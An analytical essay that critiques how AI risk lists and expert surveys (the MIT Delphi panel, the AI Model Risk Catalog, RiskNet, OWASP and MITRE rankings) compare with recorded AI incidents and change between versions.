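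The researchers set no consensus threshold for severity, and they report that experts "diverge sharply" on the chance of catastrophe. Their headline figures are averages, which a few high answers can raise. If nine experts say 5% and one says 65%, the average is 11%, even though nine of the ten put the chance well below 10%. Medians would show whether a few high answers raised the study's averages in this way.

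The panel's top concerns also varied. The category of weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of experts put it in their top three. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have appeared in 12.5% of the top-three lists.

### How much the answers moved

Between rounds, participants saw histograms of the group's ratings, other experts' written reasons, and an AI-generated summary of those reasons. Saeri and colleagues do not report how much ratings changed or whether they converged, so the final consensus may have existed from the start. Experts may also have had only one chance to revise their severity ratings, since the published example of severity feedback comes only from the third round.

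In their written comments, some experts changed their ratings and others defended them. One expert raised their rating of education's vulnerability to multi-agent risks from "minimally" to "highly" after reading other people's arguments. Another, who thought every actor was highly vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating."

### Ranking a fixed list

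The experts rated 24 subdomains that the MIT team had already compiled from published lists. They could not remove a subdomain by rating it low, or rate a danger outside those 24. The study therefore shows how the experts prioritized the subdomains, but not whether they are the right ones.

In the published comments, no participant proposes adding a risk to the list of 24. But Saeri and colleagues published only three to five comments per risk, and they do not mention asking participants what was missing. Asking this before the first ratings would have let them test whether the list was complete, as well as rank the risks on it.

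Several comments show that some categories fitted badly. One expert argued that a lack of transparency is not a risk in itself, because its harmful effects belong to other categories. Another called multi-agent systems a catalyst for other risks. Competitive dynamics has the same problem. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes Slattery, a member of the core research team, calling it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". One participant cited the suicide of a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT as harm from competitive dynamics, reasoning that competition pushes companies to keep users engaged. The ranking therefore compares causes with their own effects, and the same death can raise the ratings of both.

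The severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems, so Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate AI welfare by adapting the entries on human rights. Many found this difficult. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn against treating its low rating as a sign that it is unimportant. They also think the study undercounts harm to animals.

### The argument from events without precedent

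Expert judgment is most useful where there are no incidents to count. If a catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening in any five-year period, nine in ten such periods would pass without one. Five years with no catastrophe in an incident database would therefore tell us little about whether the chance was 10% or close to zero. Even a longer record might not help much, because it would mostly describe older and less capable systems.

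Experts can use indirect evidence, such as tests of what AI models can do and accidents in other industries. One participant extrapolated from the length of the software tasks that models could complete on their own, and expected them to handle tasks that take a human engineer 40 to 80 hours by 2030. That ability could enable sustained attacks on infrastructure. The tests provide evidence of what models can do, but experts must still judge how likely a model is to attack anything.

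Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization than about risks with some historical record, such as cybercrime. The experts' answers were therefore least consistent on the risks with the least data to use in place of expert judgment. Their answers still show that many informed people do not consider these risks negligible, which an empty incident record could not show.

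### Selection and conformity

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably worry about it more than other specialists do. Of the participants who gave a region, 79% came from North America or Europe and only two came from Africa. About 4% of those who gave an employer worked at frontier AI companies.

Selection could also distort the ranking because a different group rated each risk. If the 34 people who rated environmental harm are unusually alarmed about their own subject, that risk will rank too high. Researchers could check for this by comparing two risks using only the answers of people who rated both. The question about top concerns avoids the problem because everyone saw the full list. It produced a somewhat different order, with overreliance eighth rather than twentieth, its rank by severity.

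The panel is also not independent of the other evidence on AI risk. The paper has 188 authors, many of whom took part as experts. They include Gipiškis, whose framework is the broadest in the MIT Repository, and McGregor, who has helped to develop the AI Incident Database. Such people are obvious choices for a panel, but their agreement with the published lists or the incident record does not independently confirm either.

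Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but participants could still see the majority view in a histogram, and may have moved toward it without finding the arguments for it convincing. Dropouts could also have made agreement look stronger, if people with unusual views were more likely to be among the 58 who did not complete all three rounds. But the researchers filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

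Discussion doesn't always produce agreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exchange between AI skeptics and people concerned about AI. The two groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe differed by roughly 20 percentage points, and neither group moved substantially toward the other. To separate conformity from learning, a future Delphi study could show half its panel only the written arguments and the other half the histograms as well. If the half that saw the histograms converged much more, conformity would be a likely explanation.

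### Probabilities that nobody can check yet

The estimates run to late 2030, so it is too early to check them. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) do. Even in 2030, knowing whether a catastrophe had happened would not show whether 10% had been a good estimate. It would also be hard to judge whether some outcomes had occurred, such as a "global breakdown of truth and trust".

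The paper says its percentages summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary page, states that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. For this, the paper cites guidance from two American agencies that manage dams. Engineers can compare their estimates with past dam failures, whereas the AI estimates depend heavily on the panel and the definition of catastrophe. If the experts overestimated tenfold, a 1% chance of a million deaths would still justify strong precautions, though a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss might not.

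Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, presented the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. In a comment, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. Grilo suggested that if they would hardly change, AI might simply have become associated with the risks as it spread, without increasing them. Slattery does not appear to have replied.

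A panel member had similarly asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI. They gave the example of a statistical formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, making them less likely to get a transplant. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance would not cover, so removing the formula would not necessarily save them.

The same issue affects the estimates for catastrophe. Suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack at 20% with AI and 18% without it. AI would add only two percentage points, even if attackers used it in almost every case. Saeri and colleagues asked about two futures that both include AI. To answer Grilo's question about how much danger AI adds, they would have needed a third scenario without it.

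## How developers' and researchers' lists compare with recorded harms

The Delphi experts rated a list of risks that other people had written. Researchers can also test expert judgment by comparing the risks that experts choose to write about with recorded harms. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for AI developers and AI researchers in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They sorted the risks that both groups described, and the incidents in the AI Incident Database, into the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy. They concluded that both groups have "blind spots" for malicious use and misinformation.

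### Three sources under one scheme

The developers' lists of risks came from model cards, short documents that describe an AI model and its limits. In July 2024, Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 of them from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template text in place. After the researchers removed every card without real content, 9,668 remained, about 2% of the total.

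GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted the risks from these cards and rewrote each as a short phrase, such as "Underperforms on non-English languages". This produced 37,401 mentions. On a sample of 50 cards, its output agreed with human annotations 90% of the time.

Rao and colleagues drew the researchers' risks from 967 entries in an early version of the MIT AI Risk Repository and the recorded harms from the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. Slattery and colleagues count 777 entries in that version of the repository, so the two teams may have counted rows differently.

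People had already labeled the Repository's entries. GPT-4o labeled the developers' risks and the incidents, classifying each item three times, and Rao and colleagues kept a label if it came up at least twice. The model matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 50 developer risks and for 83% of the Repository's entries. Rao and colleagues report no separate check of the incident labels. They reviewed the finished catalog of developer risks by hand and judged less than 1% of it misclassified. That error rate is much lower than the 16% disagreement in the sample, perhaps because reviewers accept plausible labels that they would not have chosen themselves.

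| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' entries | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40% together with system safety | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | About 40% together with discrimination | 24% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
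| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues give the researchers' shares for the first two domains only in a chart, so the 40% is 100% minus the shares for the other five domains.

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical limits, sometimes in great detail. One card warns of "biases toward anime female characters". These two domains make up 81% of the developers' mentions and 51% of the incidents, so Rao and colleagues consider the developers' concerns well founded. Researchers wrote far more than developers about harm to society, which is rare among the incidents.

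In the privacy and security domain, attacks on AI systems make up 6% of researchers' entries but only 1% of incidents, while leaks of private information make up 6% of entries and 7% of incidents. The incident figure for attacks is low partly because the database's editors usually don't count a security flaw as an incident unless it has led to harm.

### Do experts have blind spots?

The DeepMind taxonomy that the MIT team started from already included malicious use and misinformation as areas, so researchers had named both of the dangers they are said to have overlooked. The claim can only be that experts give these dangers too little attention, and a share of mentions is a poor measure of that. The Delphi experts, who did rate importance, put false information among the five most severe risks.

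Shares also add up to 100%, so a group that writes a lot about one subject will appear to neglect the others. Researchers devoted 18% of their entries to socioeconomic and environmental harm. If we leave that domain out of both sources, malicious use rises to 21% of researchers' entries and 23% of incidents, and the gap shrinks from five percentage points to two. The gap for misinformation remains, at 7% of researchers' entries and 14% of incidents.

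Labeling may explain some of the remaining difference, because humans labeled the researchers' risks while GPT-4o labeled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the Repository, it wrongly assigned 32 entries to malicious use and 26 to misinformation, about 3% of the entries in each case. If GPT-4o favors these two domains, its labels would make both look more common among incidents than human labels would. The entries it wrongly left out of these domains would offset some of this effect. Rao and colleagues also note that many of the mismatches were not clear errors, because the domains overlap.

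The claim is more convincing for fraud alone. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of incidents, and disinformation and surveillance for another 7%. In the Repository's latest version, malicious use accounts for 16% of entries, but that includes 5% for cyberattacks and weapons, leaving 11% for fraud and disinformation together. Researchers who write about misuse seem to give a lot of space to weapons and hacking, while most recorded misuse consists of scams.

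For developers, the gap on malicious use is much too large for labeling to explain, but model cards are weak evidence of what developers think. Of the risk sections in these cards, 96% were exact copies of another. If 500 people adapt a model and keep its card, one developer's warning about bias appears 501 times. Rao and colleagues write that their comparison counts such copies, but the shares they give for the two largest domains, 44% and 37%, are the same as in their catalog of 2,863 risks without duplicates. Copying on this scale would normally change the shares, so the published figures may come from that catalog.

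The form also influences the answers. The researchers told GPT-4o that the text came from a card's "Risks, Bias and Limitations" section, and someone filling in a section with that heading will naturally write about bias and limitations. Many of the models also have no obvious use in a scam, so a better test would look only at models that do, such as those that generate faces or voices. One card for a text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", which Rao and colleagues reasonably call too vague to help anyone prevent fraud.

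Companies may also leave out a danger on purpose. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compared 264 AI vendors' policies on reports of security flaws with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. OpenAI, the company most often linked to misinformation incidents, called these issues "strictly out of scope" because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities" that it could fix one by one. The company plainly knew that its models say false things, but it had decided that a program that pays people for finding bugs was the wrong place to deal with them.

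Incident records are also biased toward harms that make good news stories, such as scams, which have a victim, a date and a sum of money. Simon Mylius, who developed MIT's incident tracker, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that the erosion of rights and other societal harms are "less obvious when an individual incident happens" but add up to significant harm. Rao and colleagues accept this argument for socioeconomic harm, describing researchers' interest in it as "forward-looking" even though that interest far exceeds its share of incidents. But if the record is too thin to show that researchers write too much about socioeconomic harm, it is also weak evidence that they write too little about other subjects.

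The data are also getting old. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious actors rose eightfold from 2022, while reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Malicious use was the third-largest domain in Rao and colleagues' incident data, but it is now the largest in the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. Since its share of the Repository's entries has hardly changed, the gap between researchers' lists and recorded incidents has probably widened. The gap may have narrowed for misinformation, though fewer reports don't necessarily mean fewer errors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine.

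Experts seem to write less about misinformation than its place in the record would suggest, and OWASP's voters ranked it far lower than it ranked in the incident data. Researchers probably also write too little about ordinary fraud, if the aim is to describe the harm people report today. Neither result shows that experts failed to foresee these dangers.

### RiskNet's larger collection of news

A different set of incidents would have changed the comparison. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection and labeled it with a version of the same MIT scheme. They used keywords and a language model to find 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents among 683 million records, mostly news articles. A program then grouped the reports into 54,386 incidents.

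| Subdomain | AI Incident Database, to January 2025 (Rao and colleagues) | RiskNet, to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | Most of 24% | 20% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Close to 0% | 18% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 15% | 12% |
| False or misleading information | At most 13% | 11% |
| Attacks on AI systems | 1% | 9% |
| Leaks of private information | 7% | 6% |

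RiskNet and the AI Incident Database are fairly similar in four of the six rows. They differ most in the two rows about hacking and weapons, which make up 27% of RiskNet but about 1% of the AI Incident Database. Discrimination and toxicity form the largest domain in Rao and colleagues' incident data, at 27%, but none of the domain's three subdomains is among RiskNet's top six. Each must therefore be below 6% of RiskNet, and the three together below 18%.

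Comparing the Repository with RiskNet would lead to some different conclusions from those of Rao and colleagues. Researchers' 6% for attacks on AI systems would look slightly low instead of six times too high. Researchers' interest in cyberattacks and weapons would look like a response to a common harm, although the AI Incident Database has almost no such cases.

### Why RiskNet has so many cyberattacks

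The two collections cover different periods, but this probably explains little of the difference. RiskNet includes almost all of 2025, when criminals and spies were using AI more. That November, for example, Anthropic revealed that it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used its coding assistant. But MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which covers the AI Incident Database through 2025, still shows very few cyberattacks. The later date may better explain the smaller share for discrimination, since reports of it fell that year.

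The choice of sources probably matters most. About two thirds of RiskNet's reports come from one commercial feed of Chinese news, which Zhang and colleagues describe as "AI-related negative news". Most of the rest come from a public archive of English-language news, and about 1% come from the AI Incident Database. The researchers do not explain how the feed's provider decides what counts as negative, but a provider that favors security news would raise the share of cyberattacks.

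RiskNet's rules also appear to allow more security stories. A report must include an actor, a type of event, an AI system, and a time or place. The program records whether the harm was "realized or potential", so a report of a newly discovered flaw can apparently qualify, though it usually would not qualify for the AI Incident Database.

Labeling errors could also account for a substantial part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues tested their model on incidents that experts had labeled, using the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. The model scored 0.67 for domains and 0.58 for subdomains, where 1 is perfect. The subdomain score falls to 0.37 when rare subdomains count as much as common ones. The shares for individual subdomains could therefore be quite inaccurate.

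An incident in RiskNet can also have several labels, whereas Rao and colleagues asked for only one domain. If a criminal hijacks a chatbot and uses it to break into a company, RiskNet could count the case under both cyberattacks and attacks on AI systems. The cyberattack subdomain also includes weapons, so some of its 18% may be news about military drones. Zhang and colleagues do not break the figure down further.

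The way the program groups reports could inflate the count. To avoid merging unrelated events, the program adds a report to a group only if it matches every report already there. A looser rule had put more than 260,000 reports in a single group. But the strict rule can split one incident into several, and in a test it turned 351 known incidents into 476. A cyberattack that hundreds of outlets covered could easily be counted as several incidents.

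RiskNet contains the AI Incident Database's own reports, so its makers could separate these explanations fairly easily by publishing the shares for those reports alone. If cyberattacks and weapons still made up close to 18% of them, the cause would be labeling, but if that share fell to almost nothing, the cause would be the choice of sources.

Labels can differ even when the source is the same. Rao and colleagues' 4% for socioeconomic and environmental harm is about 35 incidents, while MIT's tracker has no more than three in any year since 2015, which would be at most 30 by the end of 2024. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which several language models agreed with expert labels about as well as two experts agreed with each other. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only ten incidents, so changing one label moved the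 domain score by ten percentage points.

### Company filings and 9,001 incidents

A later study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), compares incidents with what companies told their investors. American law requires listed companies to describe their important risks in public filings. The study covers 18,229 filings from 328 companies and 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, assigned both to the 24 MIT subdomains. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings.

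The study also checked, for each incident, whether the company involved had already named that type of risk. This tests foresight better than comparing shares, which can make one risk look neglected just because a filing discusses another at length. The check was possible for the 1,901 incidents that had filings both before and after. Companies had named the risk beforehand in 45% of these cases, and in 50% they named it neither before the incident nor in the next filing.

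The results depended heavily on the kind of harm. Companies named the relevant risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, which include false information from chatbots, but for only 2% of "social system harms", which include disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem and the concentration of power. For example, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had not named the kind of risk involved when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Chance cannot explain the pattern, because when the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, companies appeared to have named 29% of the social system harms in advance, while the actual figure was 1%.

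The size of the gap depends on how broad the categories are. When Allmendinger and colleagues used the seven broad domains instead of the 24 subdomains, the share of social harms that companies never named fell from 98% to 58%. A warning about inaccurate chatbots then counted as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem. Many of the matches are also loose. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning for an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up.

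A company may know about a risk that it leaves out of a filing, because the law requires it to disclose only risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Disinformation, for example, may harm the public without costing the company anything. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore interpret the gap as a difference between the interests of investors and those of the people harmed, and argue that companies should have to report risks to both groups.

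The mix of incidents in their data also depends heavily on how incidents are selected. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents, about twice its share in Rao and colleagues' data, but only 8% of the 1,901 that the researchers could match to filings. News reports about a deepfake scam often don't identify the company whose AI the criminals used, and 45% of the malicious incidents had no named provider or user of the system. Any study limited to incidents with an identified company will leave out most of the fraud.

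Incidents seem to have had little direct influence on the filings. The researchers found 972 cases of a company disclosing a new type of AI risk. Only 6% of these disclosures came within a year of an incident of that type involving the same company. Of the same 972, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Most companies apparently added these risks because AI had become a general concern, rather than because their own systems had just caused that kind of harm.

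## What changes between versions show about the state of knowledge

Published risk lists can change for reasons unrelated to new harm. Frequent revisions could mean that experts don't yet understand the threats, or only that editors have found better names for them. A list that rarely changes is also hard to interpret.

### Three measures of churn

Churn is the sum of the additions, removals, mergers, splits, renamings and rank changes between two versions of a list. The simplest measure is retention, the share of old categories that survive. OWASP's list for language models kept three of its ten category names from 2023 to 2025: Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency. It kept eight categories by lineage, which follows a category's content whatever its name.

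Deciding which categories continue from one version to the next requires judgment. The count of eight treats Misinformation as the successor of Overreliance, although the two differ in focus. Without that match the count would be seven. It would be ten if it also included Insecure Plugin Design and Model Theft, which other categories probably absorbed at least in part.

Rank correlation measures how far the order changed. The usual formula is Spearman's:

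ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of categories and d is the difference between a category's old and new rank. A result of 1 means the order is unchanged, 0 means the old and new orders are unrelated, and −1 means the order is fully reversed.

From 2025 to 2026, two of OWASP's categories kept their rank and four moved by one place. The other four moved by two, three, four and five places. The squared differences add up to 58, so Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is 1 − 348/990, or about 0.65. Improper Output Handling, which fell from fifth to tenth, contributes 25 of the 58.

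For 2023 to 2025, the formula applies only to the eight categories that appear in both editions, ranked from one to eight in each. The squared differences between their ranks add up to 48, which gives a ρ of about 0.43. Two random orderings would agree at least that well about one time in seven, so the 2023 order was a poor guide to the 2025 order.

| Revision of the OWASP list | Kept by name | Kept by lineage | Rank correlation |
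|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.43 |
| 2025 to 2026 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.65 |

Both correlations count every change of rank, though some changes may not be meaningful. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, divide the ten categories into a leading pair, a tied middle band and a wide tail. They say that only Excessive Agency clearly moved, while the others kept their rank or shifted within their tier. The two co-led the 2026 edition, but they call this analysis exploratory and not an official OWASP document.

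Retention ignores additions, so a third measure is needed for those. Saturation is the rate at which new sources still produce new categories. Researchers who conduct interviews use it to decide when to stop. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, proposed a way to calculate it, which compares the new themes in the latest group of interviews with the themes in the first group:

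new information = new themes in the latest group ÷ themes in the first group

*Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, which used the method to study aged-care homes, describes 5% as a common threshold. In its interviews with family carers, the number of new themes fell from 22 in the first interview to zero by the fifth.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's first 43 documents produced 23 subdomains, about one for every two documents. The next 31 documents added only one, even though the number of entries more than doubled. The new subdomain was a 4.3% increase, just under the threshold.

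The comparison with interviews is too favorable to the Repository, however. Interview analysts record a new theme whenever someone raises one, whereas the MIT team put new entries into existing subdomains where it could and treated changes to the taxonomy as a separate project. Some of the later entries also appear to have no domain. The Repository may be saturated at the level of broad subdomains while still gaining new risks within them.

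### Four explanations for a change

A list can change because people had understood the threats poorly, because the technology changed, because the list's method or scope changed, or because editors renamed and regrouped its contents. Each explanation probably accounts for some of the changes in the AI lists:

| Explanation | Likely examples |
|---|---|
| Poor understanding | OWASP stopped tying overreliance to hallucination; the MIT team separated dangerous capabilities from misaligned goals |
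| New technology | Insecure Plugin Design lost its place; Vector and Embedding Weaknesses entered the OWASP list; Excessive Agency rose to third; the MIT team added multi-agent risks |
| New method or scope | Misinformation rose when OWASP began to count incidents |
| Renaming and regrouping | Insecure Output Handling became Improper Output Handling |

Only changes that fix an earlier misunderstanding are direct evidence that experts had been wrong. Even those are partly good news, since somebody noticed and corrected the error.

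OWASP's Insecure Plugin Design category dates from when developers connected models to other software mainly through plugins, a role since taken over by agents that call tools. OWASP removed the category, while MITRE only renamed the matching ATLAS technique, so the same change in technology lowers retention by lineage in OWASP's list but not in ATLAS.

MITRE had a similar problem with product names in ATT&CK, its older matrix. The slides in *MITRE ATT&CK Roadmap* (Lusty, 2025) show that the October 2024 release replaced labels such as Office 365 and Google Workspace with "Office Suite". The release also replaced Azure AD, a Microsoft login service, with "Identity Provider", because several companies sell such services. General names outlast products, so a list that adopts them will look more stable even if attacks change as quickly as before.

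The reason System Prompt Leakage became a category in 2025 is harder to identify. OWASP had already described the attack in 2023, so the new category doesn't mean that experts had just discovered it. They may have learned that it was more important than they thought, or they may have given in to popular demand.

### How much of the 2026 reshuffle came from the data

Incident records were the main new element in OWASP's 2026 list, but they may not explain its rank changes. The order had changed even more between 2023 and 2025, when OWASP relied on votes. The voters may also have changed their minds by 2026, or different people may have voted. Lambros and Wilson put the number of survey respondents at about 29, few enough that replacing a handful of them could have swapped neighboring categories.

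The disputed rise of Unbounded Consumption is easier to explain. According to Lambros and Wilson, its position came from the vote alone, as did the positions of Data and Model Poisoning and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. They could not estimate what share of the real incidents in these three categories their classifiers had found. Unbounded Consumption's own incident count therefore did not raise it, though the incident records could have done so indirectly by pushing other categories down.

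Misinformation is a more convincing example of a change in method, because it ranked much higher in the records than in the vote. To separate the two influences across the whole list, OWASP could calculate ρ between the 2025 order and the 2026 vote alone. A value close to 1 would mean that the records account for most of the reshuffle, while a value of about 0.65 would mean that the vote alone changed the order about as much as the final list did.

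### What happened when MITRE recounted software flaws

The CWE Top 25, MITRE's annual ranking of the most dangerous types of software flaw, is a better-documented example. It draws on thousands of CVE records, about 39,000 for the 2025 edition, so a lack of data is not the main problem. But only three types kept their rank in 2024, and MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2024) attributes many of the changes to a new method.

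MITRE changed the method again in 2025. Until then, its team had converted each record's label to one of a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, which often meant counting a specific flaw under a broader category. For 2025, the team kept the original, more specific labels. MITRE's *2025 Key Insights* (2025) says most of the categories that fell in the ranking may have done so because they no longer included the records of more specific flaws.

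SecurityWeek (2025) reported six new entries that year, including three kinds of buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. Programmers have known about buffer overflows for decades, so their addition probably reflects the new way of counting, though SecurityWeek doesn't give a cause for each entry.

The share of categories a list keeps between versions is probably a poor measure of how well experts understand its subject. The Top 25 kept 19 of its 25 categories, or 76%, while OWASP's list for language models kept 90% by name in its latest revision. By that measure, security experts would understand language models better than ordinary software, which is very unlikely.

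A ranking depends on its formula as well as its labels. In *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses*, Galhardo and Bojanova (2021) found that scores from MITRE's published equation depended mostly on how frequent a flaw was, and very little on how easy it was to exploit or how much damage it did. This happened because the frequencies were distributed very differently from the other scores. Galhardo and Bojanova compressed the frequencies with a double logarithm and got different rankings from the same kind of data.

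Rankings can also change between versions because they rest on few records. MITRE also ranks the weaknesses behind a much smaller set of flaws, those that attackers are known to have exploited. MITRE's *2025 KEV Methodology* (2025) notes that the weakness in 11th place had only four records, and that beyond tenth place a single record could change a rank. MITRE therefore published ten places instead of 25. OWASP's corpus similarly has few records of harm. Only 342 of its 6,639 sorted records came from AIAAIC, and the rest came from three vulnerability databases.

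The dangers have been fairly constant despite these changes in rank. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) summarizes a study of 2011 to 2020 in which injection and memory errors were the main weaknesses throughout and SQL injection consistently ranked as the most dangerous. SQL injection was still second in the 2025 Top 25.

### Is a stable list complete or only broad?

Stability between versions can be read as evidence that the taxonomies already cover most of the large dangers. OWASP's project examined thousands of records for the 2026 edition and ended up with ten categories, each traceable to one of the earlier ten. The MIT team read 31 more documents and added one subdomain. If many large dangers lacked a category, this much reading should have turned up more of them. Old software flaws also persist, which suggests that attackers have little reason to invent new methods while the old ones work.

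Broad categories can absorb almost anything, as OWASP's did with several newer attacks in 2026. Lambros and Wilson describe 20 candidates for the 2026 list, made up of the ten existing categories, six new ones and four narrower risks. The working group folded the narrower risks into existing categories. It left the six new ones off the list but continued to track them. The published list has no additions, but its editors evidently did not consider the subject settled.

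A fixed length limits how much a risk list can change between versions, and ten is a convenient number rather than a finding about AI. OWASP's main list looks settled on its own, but counting its separate list for agents, OWASP went from ten categories to 20 in about a year, with some overlap between them.

Stability between versions is better evidence of knowledge if the categories are narrow enough to exclude something. A list with the single category "things going wrong with AI" would never need to drop or add a category.

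### Sorting the same incidents twice

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by sorting old and new incidents into both the old and the new categories. If many incidents from 2023 fit the new System Prompt Leakage category, the danger was already common and the first list missed or underrated it. If almost none fit but many from 2025 do, the technology or the attackers probably changed. That conclusion would be weaker if the 2023 records lack detail, because the people reporting incidents may not have known enough to mention a system prompt.

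Researchers could test whether an old list is still as complete by sorting new incidents into its categories and counting those that don't fit. If 5% of incidents from 2023 fit none of the categories on OWASP's 2023 list, compared with 20% of those from 2025, the list has become less complete. If the figure is 5% in both years and OWASP has still replaced several categories, its editors were mostly reorganizing familiar material.

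Medical statisticians already do something like this when the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) changes. The ICD went through ten revisions in the twentieth century, according to *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes*, which calls such revisions necessary to keep up with medical knowledge and technology. A revision can make deaths from one cause appear to jump even if no more people are dying of it. To measure this, statisticians use bridge coding, in which they classify the same death certificates under the old rules and the new ones. The result for each cause is a comparability ratio:

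comparability ratio = deaths under the new rules ÷ deaths under the old rules

*Pediatric complex chronic conditions classification system version 2* applied the ninth and tenth revisions of the ICD to the same American deaths from 1996. The number with a neurologic or neuromuscular condition was 2,466 under the ninth and 2,337 under the tenth, a ratio of about 0.95. Across the main categories, the ratios ranged from 0.95 to 1.05, so the change of revision made little difference to these counts.

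The method would work for AI incidents too. Suppose analysts assign 200 records to Prompt Injection under an old list and 150 of the same records under a new one, a ratio of 0.75. If they count 200 cases one year using the old list and 180 the next using the new list, the raw count falls by 10%. Dividing 180 by 0.75 converts the second count to 240 cases under the old list, a rise of 20%.

Comparability ratios do not transfer easily between datasets. *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* warns that they differ between countries, partly because people report deaths and interpret the codes differently. A ratio calculated from OWASP's vulnerability records would probably not hold for news reports in the AI Incident Database.

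With COVID-19, the danger itself was new, and it required both new ICD codes and a rule for choosing between causes when a patient had several. As *COVID-19 as cause of death* (2025) explains, the World Health Organization told officials not to attribute a COVID-19 death to an existing disease, such as cancer, that might have made the infection worse. Incident analysts need a similar rule when a prompt injection leads to a data leak. If they switch from recording the consequence to recording the cause, the count for prompt injection could jump even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

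### The tests so far

No published study appears to have sorted the same AI incidents under two editions of the OWASP list, but several have tried part of this. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of events involving AI agents and other autonomous systems, disclosed between 2022 and September 2026, and matched them to OWASP's December 2025 list for agents. They assigned at least one category to 451 of the records and judged the other 36 to be outside the list's scope.

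Every record matched a category on the list partly because of how the researchers selected and labeled the records, so the result is limited evidence that the list is complete. The registry included only events that involved at least one mechanism specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority, and the researchers had already excluded deepfakes and audits of biased output. A record could also have several categories, and the researchers used written rules to add categories to those a curator had assigned. A second person checked the registry's existing labels but could see them, so there is no measure of independent agreement. Kumar and colleagues present the matching only as a measure of coverage.

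The test also mixes old incidents with new ones. Reporting the 2026 incidents separately would show whether a list from December 2025 covers incidents that happened after it was made. A low share of close matches among them would be an early sign that the list needs revision.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) tested the 2025 list for language models on 100 security advisories (public notices about flaws in software packages). Supply Chain applied to 44 of them, as expected in a sample of shared software components. Prompt Injection appeared with Improper Output Handling in ten advisories and with Excessive Agency in ten, and all three appeared in seven. These categories often describe different steps of one attack. Merging them would change the list a lot without changing anyone's understanding of the attack.

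Lambros and Wilson provide the clearest sign that some boundaries between categories are weak. When they used language models to sort 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected, the models reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. In their main corpus, human checks suggested that only 13% of the records labeled Vector and Embedding Weaknesses belonged there. The models confused these weaknesses with data poisoning and general data integrity problems. The figure for Hidden Context Exposure was also low, at 31%, because attackers often expose hidden instructions to write a better prompt injection.

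The categories may still be useful despite these figures. A rare category can have low precision even if a classifier seldom makes mistakes, because a few records misclassified from much larger categories can outnumber its real cases. People might also agree more often than the models did, though Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. But if every record gets a label and the labels are often wrong, full coverage is weak evidence that the categories describe the threats well.

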